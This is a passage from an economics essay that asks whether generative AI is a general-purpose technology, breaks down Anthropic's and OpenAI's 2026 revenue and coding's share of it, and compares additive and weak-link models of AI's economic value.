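PPC Land describes a patent analysis of generative AI that uses a much shorter window. More than 80 per cent of generative AI patents from 2010 to 2020 were cited within three years, and the citations came from more fields than the original patents covered. These are encouraging signs of breadth, but the patents predate ChatGPT and citations don't measure sales.

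### Measuring generality with job advertisements

Employers may advertise for a skill years before related inventions appear in patents. In *Could Machine Learning be a General Purpose Technology?*, Goldfarb, Taska and Teodoridis (2022) used 202 million American job advertisements from January 2010 to October 2019 to study 21 technologies listed in the research firm Gartner's "hype cycle" reports. Gartner chose these technologies for the attention they were attracting rather than for their eventual success, which makes the study especially useful here.

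The researchers ranked each technology on four measures:

- how evenly the jobs that mentioned it were spread across industries
- how many of those jobs were in research
- what share of those jobs were in research
- how evenly the research jobs were spread across industries

Machine learning ranked near the top on all four in 2019. It often appeared in the same job advertisements as five related skills, including data science and data mining, so Goldfarb and colleagues treat the six as a cluster that is relatively likely to be a general-purpose technology. Cloud computing, robotics and telecommunications also did fairly well. 3D printing, blockchain (the shared record-keeping system behind cryptocurrencies), nanotechnology and the internet of things looked unlikely to become general-purpose technologies in their current form.

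Nanotechnology suggests that generality can be hard to recognise early. Bekar and colleagues write that its potential was clear early on, citing a book from 1996, and a later patent study found some of the expected signs. Yet in 2019 the job advertisements that mentioned it were still concentrated in relatively few industries. The two measures can differ because patents record invention, while job advertisements come closer to recording adoption.

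If we count the machine-learning cluster as one technology, four of 16 hyped technologies showed substantial signs of generality. That success rate of a quarter is very rough. It is probably too high, because the study included only technologies common enough for employers to list as skills, which left out ideas that disappeared completely. The sample also excluded mobile phones and tablets, which were too broad to match to a particular skill. And the method only ranks technologies against each other, with no threshold for counting one as general.

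The measures helped to predict patent activity five years later, even after the researchers accounted for earlier patents. But machine learning would not have stood out in 2010, two years before the AlexNet breakthrough, because few industries were advertising jobs in it. A low score today is therefore weak evidence that a young technology such as quantum computing will stay narrow.

### The light bulb, the dynamo and the microscope

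Baily and colleagues compare generative AI with three older inventions. The light bulb represents an ordinary innovation, which stops adding to growth once its market is saturated. The dynamo represents a general-purpose technology, and the microscope represents an "invention in the method of invention", which makes research more productive.

Baily and colleagues are concerned with productivity, but their three comparisons also suggest different paths for sales. A light-bulb market may shrink once everyone has enough light, as British spending on lighting eventually did. A dynamo market can keep growing as users find new things to power. Sales of microscopes can stay small even if the discoveries made with them are very valuable, because the microscope's maker doesn't share in the profits from a new drug. If AI mainly contributed to research, its benefit could be enormous while its revenue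 stayed modest, unless AI companies took a share of the resulting profits or did the research themselves.

The 2025 paper found "substantial evidence" that generative AI resembles both the dynamo and the microscope. In the abstract of the more cautious 2026 version, Baily and colleagues call the evidence "suggestive", although they conclude that there is strong evidence of potential. In the newer figures, 31 per cent of job advertisements in the information sector mentioned AI skills in May 2026, up from 10 per cent in 2021. The average across all sectors was 7 per cent. Demand for AI skills was growing quickly but was still uneven, which fits a technology with one very strong use at least as well as a general one.

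Their evidence for the microscope comparison includes AI-related patents, which rose by about 50 per cent soon after 2018 and stayed at that level. Most of that increase came before ChatGPT, so it may be due more to earlier kinds of machine learning. They also find that in 2023 about 60 public companies a quarter began mentioning AI in connection with research. Executives have good reasons to mention a fashionable technology to investors, so this is weaker evidence than a record of how researchers used AI.

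The 2026 version also cites Yin, Vu and Persico (2026), who warn that estimates of how many jobs AI could affect change greatly with their assumptions. This weakens one of the main arguments for expecting wide adoption, because claims that AI can help with most kinds of work are often based on these estimates.

A harder problem is that expert systems might have passed a similar test in 1985. Companies in many industries were trying them, software firms were selling tools for building them, and the computers that ran them were improving quickly. Generative AI has far more users than expert systems ever did, but a consultancy survey cited in the 2025 paper found that more than 80 per cent of firms using it saw no tangible effect on company-wide earnings.

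Weak early results don't show whether a technology will stay narrow either. The IMF (2025) points out that steam power at first did little for overall productivity because the sectors using it were a small part of the economy. A technology that will eventually transform the economy can therefore look at first much like one that will disappoint. Better evidence is whether customers keep paying after the trial period and whether use spreads beyond the first industry.

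### Whether the category is useful

The economic historian Alexander Field argued in 2011 that the category of general-purpose technologies may obscure more than it clarifies. The cotton gin, which separates cotton fibres from seeds, had one purpose and arguably very large effects, while the felt-tipped pen has many purposes but was only a slight improvement on other pens. Field also doubted that steam, electricity and information technology had enough in common for one theory to cover them all.

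Bekar and colleagues reply that the felt-tipped pen fails one of their six tests because it has close substitutes. People could use ballpoints instead, whereas computers could not exist without electricity. They accept that a narrow invention such as the cotton gin can have some of the same effects as a general one. They see technologies as ranging continuously from very specific to very general, and argue that economists can still usefully study the general end, just as they study monopolies without knowing exactly how many competitors it takes to end one.

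Their answer works better for the pen than for the cotton gin. If narrow inventions can have effects as large as general ones, an invention's generality is a poor guide to the size of its effects. Economists also disagree about which technologies are general-purpose. Vernon Ruttan, for instance, included nuclear energy among six general-purpose technologies in a 2006 book on military research, although its civilian use is almost entirely in power stations.

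Bekar and colleagues also argue that failing to find the six characteristics in a technology never proves that it lacks them, since further research might reveal them. They use this point against the patent studies that questioned whether electricity was a general-purpose technology, but it also makes the category hard to use for forecasting, because supporters of almost any disappointing technology can say that its wider uses haven't appeared yet.

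Calling all these technologies general-purpose can also hide differences that matter to buyers. Agrawal and colleagues note that economists have concentrated on what the technologies have in common, although each provides a distinct benefit, such as power from steam or easier communication from the internet. A mill owner and an insurance company had different reasons to buy, different costs of reorganisation and different substitutes. Those details determine what each would pay, and economists can study them without first deciding whether the technology is general.

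## Where AI revenue and use are concentrated in 2026

The first companies to make large profits from modern AI mostly used it themselves instead of selling it. Google used machine learning to choose which advertisements to show beside search results, and Netflix used it to suggest films. Two Netflix executives estimated in 2015 that recommendations and personalisation saved the company more than $1 billion a year, mainly because fewer subscribers cancelled. These uses fit Bresnahan's description of early commercial AI as narrow but very profitable.

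They were also easy to adopt. Google already placed its advertisements by computer and recorded every click, so engineers could install a better ranking program without changing anyone else's job. Bresnahan observes that early AI succeeded with both commercial and technical customers where firms did not first need a "digital transformation", a reorganisation of their work around software and data. He argues that wider use requires this reorganisation as well as new inventions. Large profits in advertising were therefore weak evidence that other industries would soon follow.

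No sound figure exists for AI's share of advertising revenue. An estimate could include nearly all revenue from search and social media advertisements, because machine learning helps choose most of them, or it could include only the revenue that AI adds. If an advertising system earns $100 with AI and would earn $80 with simpler software, AI adds $20, but nobody outside the company can observe the $80. Meta said in October 2025 that sales through its most automated advertising tools were running at more than $60 billion a year. That figure measures how much advertising was bought through those tools, not how much revenue AI added.

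None of this revenue counts toward the market for AI as defined at the start, because advertisers pay for customers' attention, not for AI. Totals of AI spending can therefore leave out extremely profitable narrow uses.

### Anthropic's customers

Model developers sell AI directly, and Anthropic has published unusually detailed accounts. On 26 October it filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its first public sale of shares, and it added third-quarter results a week later. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that the company's revenue for the three months to September was $17 billion, up from $11.6 billion in the previous quarter and $1.4 billion a year earlier.

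| Period | Revenue | Share that customers paid by usage | Largest customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $4.6 billion | 83% | two with 12% each |
| First half of 2026 | $16.3 billion | 80% | top five: about 29% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | 78% | top five: 21% |

Most of these figures come from Sacra's *Anthropic*, an analyst's profile, and 极客公园's *看了招股书，我终于知道为什么Anthropic不在乎用户了*, a Chinese analysis of the prospectus. The 29 per cent for the first half is calculated from the five largest customers' share of revenue over nine months (about 25 per cent) and in the third quarter (21 per cent), assuming they were the same five customers.

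Subscription revenue includes plans for teams and large companies as well as individuals, according to 极客公园. Individual subscriptions must therefore bring in less than the remaining fifth, possibly much less. People often overlook this and equate usage fees with businesses and subscriptions with individuals. Kahn (2026), for example, contrasts business customers who pay by usage with individual subscribers in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*.

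A small number of organisations provide most of the revenue. In the year to September 2026, about 11,900 customers each spent at least $100,000, up from about 950 a year earlier. These customers provided 74 per cent of revenue and spent an average of about $2.2 million each. Sacra counts roughly 40 million smaller customers, whose average spending works out at about $230 a year, close to the price of one basic individual subscription.

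Even so, Anthropic is a very small expense for most of its large customers. Half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, pay it $100,000 a year, but this was less than 0.1 per cent of those companies' total expenses in the third quarter, according to *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026). The technology analyst Ben Bajarin takes the filing as a sign that the market is at a very early stage. He may be right, but the percentage could be just as low at a company where programmers use Claude heavily and no one else uses it.

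A company can also come to rely less on its largest customers while still relying on one use. *Anthropic招股书，全招了* (程, 2026) repeats some investors' guess that Anthropic's two largest customers in 2025 were Cursor and GitHub Copilot, which both sell coding tools. If the guess is right, at least 24 per cent of Anthropic's revenue that year came from coding through those two companies. No customer accounted for more than 10 per cent of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, so Anthropic now depends less on any one buyer. It may depend on coding as much as before, because its own Claude Code serves the same programmers.

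A further 5 to 7 per cent of revenue in those nine months came from customers who were breaking Anthropic's rules. Some outside experts think many of them were sending Claude enormous numbers of questions to train their own models on the answers. If so, surveys of workers and firms would miss a use that is one of Anthropic's larger sources of revenue.

### How much of the revenue comes from coding

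Anthropic doesn't publish how much of its revenue comes from coding. The revenue note in its accounts lists only usage fees and subscriptions, and either can include payments from both programmers and lawyers.

Claude Code provided about 18 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in February 2026, according to rough outside figures. InterCapital, an investment firm, puts Claude Code's run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a year, at $1 billion in November 2025 and $2.5 billion by February 2026. PitchBook (2026) also gives $2.5 billion. The State of AI puts Anthropic's total run rate in February at $14 billion. Coding's real share was probably higher, because the 18 per cent leaves out everything that Cursor, GitHub and similar companies paid for Claude. However, some people use Claude Code for work other than programming, as they do Codex.

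According to the prospectus, employees on Claude's plan for large companies who didn't use Claude Code cost their employers an average of less than $75 a month in the third quarter of 2026. The top 5 per cent of those who did use it cost about 20 times as much, or nearly $1,500. The 20-times figure covers only these heavy users, although 极客公园 at one point applies it to all Claude Code users.

The average for all Claude Code users could be much lower. If the top 5 per cent spent $1,500 each and the rest spent nothing, the average would be $75, the same as for people who don't use it. The other 95 per cent must spend something, so the average programmer who uses Claude Code probably does cost more than a non-user. The published figures aren't detailed enough to determine whether the difference is twofold or tenfold.

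The effective number of uses depends on coding's share of Anthropic's revenue, which is uncertain. The table shows the effective number for four possible shares, assuming that the rest of the revenue comes from ten other uses of equal size. The last column gives the highest possible value for each share, which would require the rest to come from a huge number of tiny uses.

| Assumption about coding | Share of revenue | Effective number with ten other uses | Highest possible value |
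|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code is the only source | 18% | 10 | 31 |
| Same as its share of Claude.ai conversations in November 2025 | 34% | 6.3 | 8.7 |
| Half of revenue | 50% | 3.6 | 4 |
| All usage fees are for coding | 79% | 1.6 | 1.6 |

The first and last rows are extremes. Roughly 3 to 7 is a reasonable guess, but it depends on treating coding as a single use and on a share that only Anthropic could check.

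### OpenAI's consumers

OpenAI has a very different mix of customers. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, said in early 2026 that business customers brought in about 40 per cent of revenue, and she expected the share to approach half by the end of the year. Most of the rest came from consumers who subscribe to ChatGPT. The 40 per cent figure doesn't separate companies that buy ChatGPT for their staff from developers who build OpenAI's models into their own products.

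Claude is forecast to have less than a fifth as many weekly American users as ChatGPT in 2026, but Anthropic's revenue early that year was about four-fifths of OpenAI's. EMARKETER's *Anthropic files to go public, testing investor appetite for enterprise AI* forecasts that 30 per cent of American internet users will use ChatGPT every week in 2026, 21.8 per cent Google's Gemini and 5.4 per cent Claude. OpenAI put its revenue at about $2 billion a month that spring, while Anthropic earned about $1.6 billion a month in the first quarter. Anthropic's quarterly revenue had more than tripled by the autumn.

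The order also changes when companies are ranked by number of business customers. Anthropic passed OpenAI on this measure in April 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), which used data from Ramp, a corporate card company. Ramp's customers are American and include many start-ups, so the ranking may not hold for businesses in general.

Much consumer use brings in no money. Anthropic records the cost of computing for free users as a sales and marketing expense, because it hopes some of them will subscribe or recommend Claude at work. OpenAI has begun testing advertisements on its free and cheapest plans, which could bring in money from more consumer use. If chatbot advertising works like search advertising, most of the advertising revenue will come from the small minority of conversations that are about things people might buy.

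### What people and firms do with AI

The largest public study of ChatGPT is by OpenAI economists and David Deming of Harvard University, who published it in September 2025. They used software to classify about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025, without anyone reading the messages. The sample covered only consumer plans, so it left out company accounts and developers.

Practical guidance and writing each made up about 28 per cent of messages, and seeking information another 21 per cent. Computer programming accounted for 4.2 per cent, and questions about products to buy, which are the most likely to interest advertisers, for about 2 per cent. Messages unrelated to work, which employers are the least likely to pay for, rose from 53 per cent of the total in June 2024 to 73 per cent a year later.

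The effective number of uses is about 4.6 with the study's seven broad categories and about 12 with its two dozen finer ones, such as translation, tutoring and health advice. The largest of the finer categories, requests for specific information, accounted for 18 per cent of use. ChatGPT's consumer use is therefore fairly broad on either list, and its main uses are quite different from Claude's.

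In one week of November 2025, Anthropic classified about a million requests sent through its API, which lets customers' own software call the model. Because these customers pay by the token, the requests are a closer guide to revenue than the Claude.ai conversations that Anthropic's Economic Index sampled in the same week. Computer and mathematical work made up nearly half of the API requests, compared with about a third of the Claude.ai conversations. The ten most common tasks made up 32 per cent of API requests, compared with 24 per cent on Claude.ai. The effective number of occupational groups was at most about 5 for API requests, compared with about 7 for Claude.ai.

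Even the API sample leaves out requests through Amazon's and Google's clouds, and cloud marketplaces brought in 48 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. Models released in the six months before September 2026 provided more than 80 per cent of third-quarter revenue, according to Lorica (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO*. The sample also misses use of those models, because none of them existed when Anthropic collected it in November.

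Coding is much less prominent in surveys of firms. When the US Census Bureau asked firms how they used AI in the winter of 2023–24, common answers were marketing automation, virtual agents such as customer service chatbots, and the analysis of data and text. Only about one firm in twenty used AI then, and coding agents did not yet exist as products, so the order may have changed. But most firms employ no programmers, so coding will always look small in a survey that counts every firm equally.

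AI use also varies widely by firm size and industry. Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, found that 20 per cent of EU firms with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5 per cent in 2024. The share was 17 per cent among small firms, 55 per cent among large ones, and more than 60 per cent among firms in information and communication. In these figures, a firm that tried a translation tool counts the same as one that rebuilt its customer service around AI.

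### Counting people, conversations, tokens and dollars

Coding is either a minor use of AI or the main one, depending on the unit and the customers.

| What is counted | Customers and period | Coding's share |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | ChatGPT consumer plans, May 2024 to June 2025 | 4% |
| Conversations | Claude.ai, November 2025 | 34% |
| API requests | Developers using Claude, November 2025 | nearly half |
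| Tokens | OpenRouter, late 2025 | more than half |
| Dollars | Business spending on AI applications, 2025 | 21% |

The Claude figures cover all computer and mathematical work, which is slightly broader than coding. The rows also cover different groups of people. ChatGPT's users include retired people and parents of schoolchildren, while OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers, so differences in the unit of measurement can't explain the entire range.

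Coding's share of tokens is high because a coding agent sends the model a lot of text. It may read a dozen files, change one, run a test and then resend much of the same text with the error message. On OpenRouter, coding requests often contained more than 20,000 tokens.

Token counts are still a poor measure of revenue because prices per token vary widely. Anthropic, for example, charges five times as much per token for Fable 5.1 as for Sonnet 5.5. In one week of August 2026, OpenAI's cheap GPT-5.6 Luna ranked third on OpenRouter by tokens, while Claude Opus 5 ranked ninth. OpenRouter warns that token counts don't directly measure spending.

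The 21 per cent in the last row comes from Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic. It estimated that businesses spent $19 billion on generative AI applications in 2025, including $4 billion on coding and $7.2 billion on general assistants such as ChatGPT Enterprise and Microsoft Copilot. If we treat the general assistants as one use, the effective number of uses is at most about 5. If they serve ten uses of equal size, it is above 10. Menlo's total excludes direct payments to model developers, and coding may well make up a larger share of those.

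Dollar figures can also be misleading, because customers sometimes spend money by mistake. An AI consultant told Axios that one client had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in a month. The story is second-hand, but if true, the amount was equivalent to more than 4 per cent of Anthropic's revenue for the second quarter of 2026.

### Why coding came first

One explanation for coding's lead is that it is the first of many markets. Programmers were the first to use AI agents heavily because they understood them and could connect them to other software. But agents that can read files, run programs, notice mistakes and try again are also useful in an accounts department. Codex's spread beyond software developers supports this explanation.

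Programmers also introduce AI to their colleagues. In its prospectus, Anthropic describes software developers as influential judges of technical tools who often push their employers to adopt new ones. The company says most of its growth has come this way, so it needs a smaller sales force than other large software suppliers. If that is right, selling AI for coding today also helps spread it to other uses. Hobbyists who bought early personal computers similarly created a market for people who wrote office software.

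The other explanation is that coding is unusually suitable for AI. A programmer can run new code against a set of tests and find many mistakes within seconds, while a mistake in a contract may stay hidden until a lawsuit. Source code is already text in files that a model can read and change. Coding therefore needs less of the reorganisation that Bresnahan describes, much as online advertising did. Programmers are also more likely than most office workers to put up with a tool that fails one time in five, because they know how to fix its mistakes.

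Lorica also argues that companies may order more software when it becomes cheaper to make, but that processing insurance claims faster doesn't produce more claims, so cheaper AI could reduce the total amount of paid work.

Anthropic's Opus 5.5 reduced customers' cost per task by about 40 per cent compared with Opus 5, according to the company's prospectus, as quoted in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026). A customer must therefore give the model about two-thirds more tasks before its spending returns to the old level. A software company may find those tasks in a long list of features it would like to build, but an insurer that already uses AI for every claim has no more claims to process, so its spending will fall unless it finds other work for the model.

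However, most insurers are far from that point. Suppose an insurer pays people $20 million a year to process a million claims, and AI could do the work for $1 each. The AI seller's revenue would rise from nothing to $1 million, even though total spending on claims processing fell by 95 per cent. Lorica's argument implies a limit on how large such a market can eventually become, since the seller can never collect more than the old cost of the work, but the market can still grow rapidly at first. Many other kinds of work are like claims processing, and together they cost far more than programming.

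Cybersecurity fits both explanations. The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO, potentially beating OpenAI to Wall Street* attributes Anthropic's growth to demand for coding and, more recently, to its Mythos model, which found more than 10,000 previously unknown security flaws in major operating systems. Security is a second market with its own budgets, as expected if coding is the first of many. But like buyers of coding tools, security buyers are technical, and they can test whether a flaw is real by trying to exploit it. Growth in law, insurance or marketing would be much better evidence that AI revenue is spreading.

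### Whether other revenue is catching up

If coding is the first of many markets for AI, revenue from other work should eventually grow faster than coding revenue, and spending per user outside programming should rise as agents take on longer tasks. If coding is an exception, many office workers may use AI, but their employers will keep paying little per worker, and most revenue will still come from programmers and other technical staff.

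No AI company publishes its revenue from uses other than coding over time, so the growth of that revenue has to be estimated indirectly. Anthropic's revenue rose from about $2 billion in the last quarter of 2025 to $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026. Computer and mathematical work fell from 34 per cent of Claude.ai conversations in November 2025 to roughly 30 per cent in the June 2026 Economic Index. If those shares applied to revenue, revenue from other uses would have grown about sixfold in half a year and revenue from coding about fivefold.

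The result barely changes if a coding conversation brings in five times as much revenue as any other, as long as that ratio stays the same. But coding agents have been working longer at a stretch and using more tokens. If the ratio doubled from five to ten over the period, coding revenue grew more than sixfold and other revenue less than fourfold. Revenue outside coding has almost certainly risen fast, but it is unclear whether it has risen faster than coding revenue.

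Anthropic's best evidence for a broader market is Claude Cowork, an agent for office work released as a research preview in January 2026. Cowork can read files, move between applications and complete multi-step tasks without showing the user any code. Anthropic says that more people adopted it than had adopted Claude Code at the same stage. This is encouraging, but it is a comparison of users rather than revenue, and Cowork had many more existing customers who could try it. Anthropic was far smaller when Claude Code appeared in February 2025. Its revenue was less than $1.2 billion in the first half of that year, whereas by January 2026 it was earning at a rate of more than $9 billion a year.

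The average cost for employees who don't use Claude Code is less than $75 a month, which fits the view that coding is unusual. A self-service seat on the same plan starts at $20 a month before usage charges, so these employees' use of the models costs less than $55 a month on average. An agent doing a large part of somebody's job would probably cost far more.

Small payments can still add up to a large market if enough people make them. If a company with 10,000 employees, 500 of them programmers, pays $70 a month for each of the other 9,500 to use AI, it spends $665,000 a month on them. It would have to spend an average of $1,330 a month on each programmer to match that. However, few companies have bought AI subscriptions for all their staff, and the employees who still lack one would probably use it less than those who have one.

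One case in law suggests, weakly, that other professions are spending substantial sums on models. Sacra cites a *Forbes* report that Spellbook, which sells contract-review software, moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing product for lawyers. PwC, a consultancy that helps to sell Claude, reports that Claude cut one insurance underwriting process from ten weeks to ten days. Neither report includes the amount a customer paid, so these are better examples of demand than measures of it.

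In September 2026 Anthropic began merging Cowork with its ordinary chat service, so users can move from a question to a long task in the same conversation. This will probably help people discover new uses, but it may also make it even harder to tell from product sales what customers are paying for.

Scientific research has not yet emerged as a significant source of AI revenue, though Amodei and Hassabis expect much from this narrow use. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that about 950 Claude agents had spent 21 hours searching biological data and had helped identify an enzyme system whose function is still unknown. The agents used 210 million tokens, which would cost between $2,100 and $10,500 at Fable 5.1's list prices of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. A hundred such searches would cost a drug company at most about $1 million.

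## How the value of AI depends on the share of work it can do

Current revenue reflects what AI can already do for its customers. Economists who estimate its eventual value usually start with how much of the economy's work AI could do and how much cheaper that work would become. Their estimates vary enormously, partly because they choose different figures and partly because they combine them differently.

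### Adding up the savings

Suppose a bank spends 10 per cent of its budget on answering customers' questions, and AI makes that work 30 per cent cheaper. The bank's total costs fall by 3 per cent. The additive method, based on a rule economists call Hulten's theorem, repeats this calculation for every task in the economy and adds up the results. The blog post *AI Economics* (2026) calculates the gain in productivity by multiplying four numbers: the share of work AI could do, the part of that work worth automating, labour's share of the cost, and the saving in labour.

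The best-known estimate of this kind comes from *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025), a paper that the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu first circulated in 2024. He assumed that AI could help with about 20 per cent of American work, and that 23 per cent of that work would be worth automating within ten years, a figure he took from Svanberg's study of computer vision. Two experiments, on writing and customer support, suggested an average labour saving of 27 per cent.

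| Input | Acemoglu | A more optimistic example |
|---|---|---|
| Work AI could help with | 20% | 50% |
| Part of it worth automating | 23% | 50% |
| Labour's share of the cost | 53% | 53% |
| Saving in labour | 27% | 40% |
| Total gain in productivity | 0.66% | 5.3% |

Acemoglu's total covers a decade, so it adds less than 0.1 percentage points a year to growth. He thought even this might be too high, because writing and customer support are easier for AI to learn than much of the work it would take on later.

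None of the changes in the right-hand column is extreme, but together they raise the result eightfold. Later in 2024, Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's inputs and estimated about 0.7 percentage points a year, roughly ten times his figure. The 23 per cent is probably the most outdated input, since it assumes a separately trained model for each task.

Another approach starts from the hours people spend using AI. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, a discussion of an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, cites a study of American adults in August 2024. About 40 per cent of them used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of all working hours. The study estimated that this raised labour productivity by between 0.125 and 0.875 per cent, which implies that AI saved about a quarter of the time in those hours. Multiplied by labour's share of costs, that gain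 is about 10 to 70 per cent of Acemoglu's total for the decade.

*Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that the method leaves out the most important ways AI could affect the economy, above all through research. For instance, productivity growth might double if more scientific fields came to rely on heavy computing. This is a fair criticism of the estimate's scope, because the additive method measures savings on work people already do and doesn't count the value of a new drug or a new industry.

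It also becomes unreliable when savings are large. A firm's spending on a task is a good guide to the value of a small improvement in that task, but not to what happens when the task becomes almost free.

### When production needs every task

In 1993, the economist Michael Kremer named a theory of production after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure caused the space shuttle *Challenger* to break apart in 1986. In such a theory, a weak link is a task that limits the output of the whole process however well the other tasks go.

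Suppose ten people each do one of ten tasks, and every unit of the product requires one unit of each task. Now suppose AI does nine of the tasks for free. Output doesn't rise if the tenth person still works alone, because she can't work faster. If the other nine can join her on the tenth task, output rises tenfold.

Most production is less rigid than this. The elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, measures how easily a firm can make up for a shortage of one task by doing more of another. It is zero in the example. Whenever it is below one, even an unlimited amount of some tasks produces only a limited output. The arithmetic is simplest when it is one half. Let $s$ be the share of costs that went to the tasks AI takes over, and let $a$ be the amount of those tasks AI does, relative to the amount people used to do. If the people who did them don't move to other tasks, output relative to its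 starting level is

$$Y = \frac{1}{\dfrac{s}{a} + (1-s)}$$

As the automated tasks become free and unlimited, $s/a$ shrinks to zero and output approaches $1/(1-s)$.

| Share of tasks that become free | Additive method | Weak links, $\sigma = 0.5$ | Weak links, $\sigma = 0.3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.05 |
| 50% | 1.50 | 2 | 1.35 |
| 90% | 1.90 | 10 | 2.7 |
| 95% | 1.95 | 20 | 3.6 |

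In the additive method, every task with the same cost adds the same amount, whereas with weak links the last tasks to be automated add the most. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, automating the first 90 per cent of tasks adds nine times the original output, and automating the next 5 per cent adds ten times. At an elasticity of 0.3 the gains are much smaller, but going from 90 to 95 per cent still adds more than twice as much as automating the first 50 per cent.

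The last column raises $1/(1-s)$ to the power $\sigma/(1-\sigma)$, a general formula from *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026) by the Stanford economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti. They apply it to software, which they put at about 2 per cent of American GDP. Free and unlimited software would raise GDP by about 2 per cent if the elasticity is one half, and by less if it is 0.3. Their estimate of software's share comes from the publishing industries, so it leaves out programs that banks and manufacturers write for themselves, but even three times that share would raise GDP by only about 6 per cent at an elasticity of one half. They also consider AI that does half of all paid labour, or a third of GDP, for free. This would raise GDP by just under 20 per cent at an elasticity of 0.3.

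These results depend heavily on the assumption that nobody changes jobs. If the people and equipment that AI replaced moved to the remaining tasks and were just as productive there, output would be higher by a further factor of $1/(1-s)$. If AI took over the work behind a third of GDP, the gain would be nearly 80 per cent rather than just under 20. An accountant needs time to retrain as an electrician, so the lower figure is a better guide to the first few years and the higher one to the long run.

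### What past automation suggests

The rise in computing power has already been a strong test of the idea of weak links. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes Jones's observation that an ordinary desk now holds about 100 million times the computing power of the best computers of the early 1970s. Yet American economic growth stayed at around 2 per cent a year.

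Jones and Tonetti tried to measure how much past growth came from automating more tasks, rather than from better machines for tasks already automated. They estimated that if American businesses had automated nothing new after 1950, but machines and workers had improved as fast as they did, at least 87 per cent of productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened. If that is right, machines raised productivity mostly by taking over new tasks.

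The calculation relies on uncertain data about automation. Nobody has a record of which tasks businesses automated in which year, so Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's research tool to estimate it, a step they call "heroic". If the true rate of automation was half the estimate, their lower limit for how much faster machines improved than people falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. Lowering the elasticity to 0.1 reduces the lost growth from 87 per cent to 57 per cent.

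They then simulated the future in a model where automation also speeds up research, which leads to more automation. If AI continues the historical pattern, incomes in 2060 are only 13 per cent higher than on the old trend. If machines everywhere improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6 per cent a year by 2030, and it eventually rises without limit if AI can do every task. If people must always do some of the work, such as running a kindergarten or sitting up with a dementia patient, growth eventually falls back to the rate at which people get better at that work.

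Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the disagreement between economists and AI companies to weak links. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) shows that timing also matters a great deal. In Jones and Tonetti's fastest case, growth reaches 13 per cent by 2040, whereas Bayesian Investor forecasts at least 30 per cent, expecting automation to come earlier than the two economists assume. Someone can accept the theory of weak links and still forecast an enormous economy if they expect few weak links to remain.

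### Tasks that depend on each other

Weak links also matter within a single job. In Kremer's theory, the quality of a product is the quality of each task multiplied together. If a job has ten tasks and each goes right 95 per cent of the time, the whole job goes right about 60 per cent of the time. If AI does nine of the tasks perfectly, raising the last one from 95 to 99 per cent improves the whole job's success rate by 4 percentage points, compared with 2.5 before. Automating the other nine tasks has made the remaining human task more valuable.

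Gans and Goldfarb (2026) add in *O-Ring Automation* that the worker now has more time for the work AI can't do. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans gives the example of a lawyer who no longer reviews routine documents and can think harder about strategy. Partial automation can therefore raise workers' pay, and some of the value AI creates goes to those workers rather than to AI companies. Whether the lawyer's firm still needs as many lawyers depends on how many more clients come when its service gets cheaper or better.

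Gans and Goldfarb also find that firms may have to automate several tasks together or none, since automating one changes the payoff from automating the others. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, reach a similar result by studying the order in which tasks are done. If AI does several steps in a row, a person can check just the final result, but if a person does every second step, somebody must check the AI's work each time.

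The time AI saves depends on where the steps it can do fall in a process, as well as on their share of the work. Suppose a process has five steps that each take a person an hour, and AI can do three of them, or 60 per cent, getting each right 90 per cent of the time. The AI's own work takes negligible time, each check takes 20 minutes, and the AI tries again until its work passes. If the three steps are consecutive, one check can cover them all. Checking then takes about 27 minutes on average, including repeats, and the whole process takes about 2 hours 27 minutes. If the steps alternate with human ones, each needs its own check, and the process takes about 3 hours 7 minutes.

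It can even make sense to give AI a step that a person does better, if that joins two groups of AI steps into one. The reliability of each step then matters a great deal. A chain of ten steps succeeds about 35 per cent of the time if each step is 90 per cent reliable, and about 90 per cent of the time if each is 99 per cent reliable. A small improvement in a model may therefore lead one firm to reorganise a department, even if it changes nothing at another.

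Demirer, Horton and colleagues compared these predictions with records of how people use Claude. AI tended to do consecutive steps, and of two similar steps, it was more likely to do the one whose neighbours it also did. AI did fewer of the steps suited to it when those steps were scattered. A language model inferred the order of tasks for most occupations, but the results also held for business processes that practitioners had put in order. The pattern fits the theory, but it could also arise because neighbouring steps resemble each other in ways the data don't capture.

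Learning can also link tasks. *Workflows and Automation* describes workers who keep doing a task that a machine could do, because the practice makes them better at the rest of the job. Automating the first few linked tasks adds little or nothing to output, and automating the rest adds much more.

An insurer may pay little for AI that reads claims if people must still look up the policy, check for fraud and write to the customer. AI that does all four tasks could be worth far more than four times as much. A seller whose model improves across many tasks can therefore earn more from each existing use and also gain new ones.

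### More code, but not nearly as much more software

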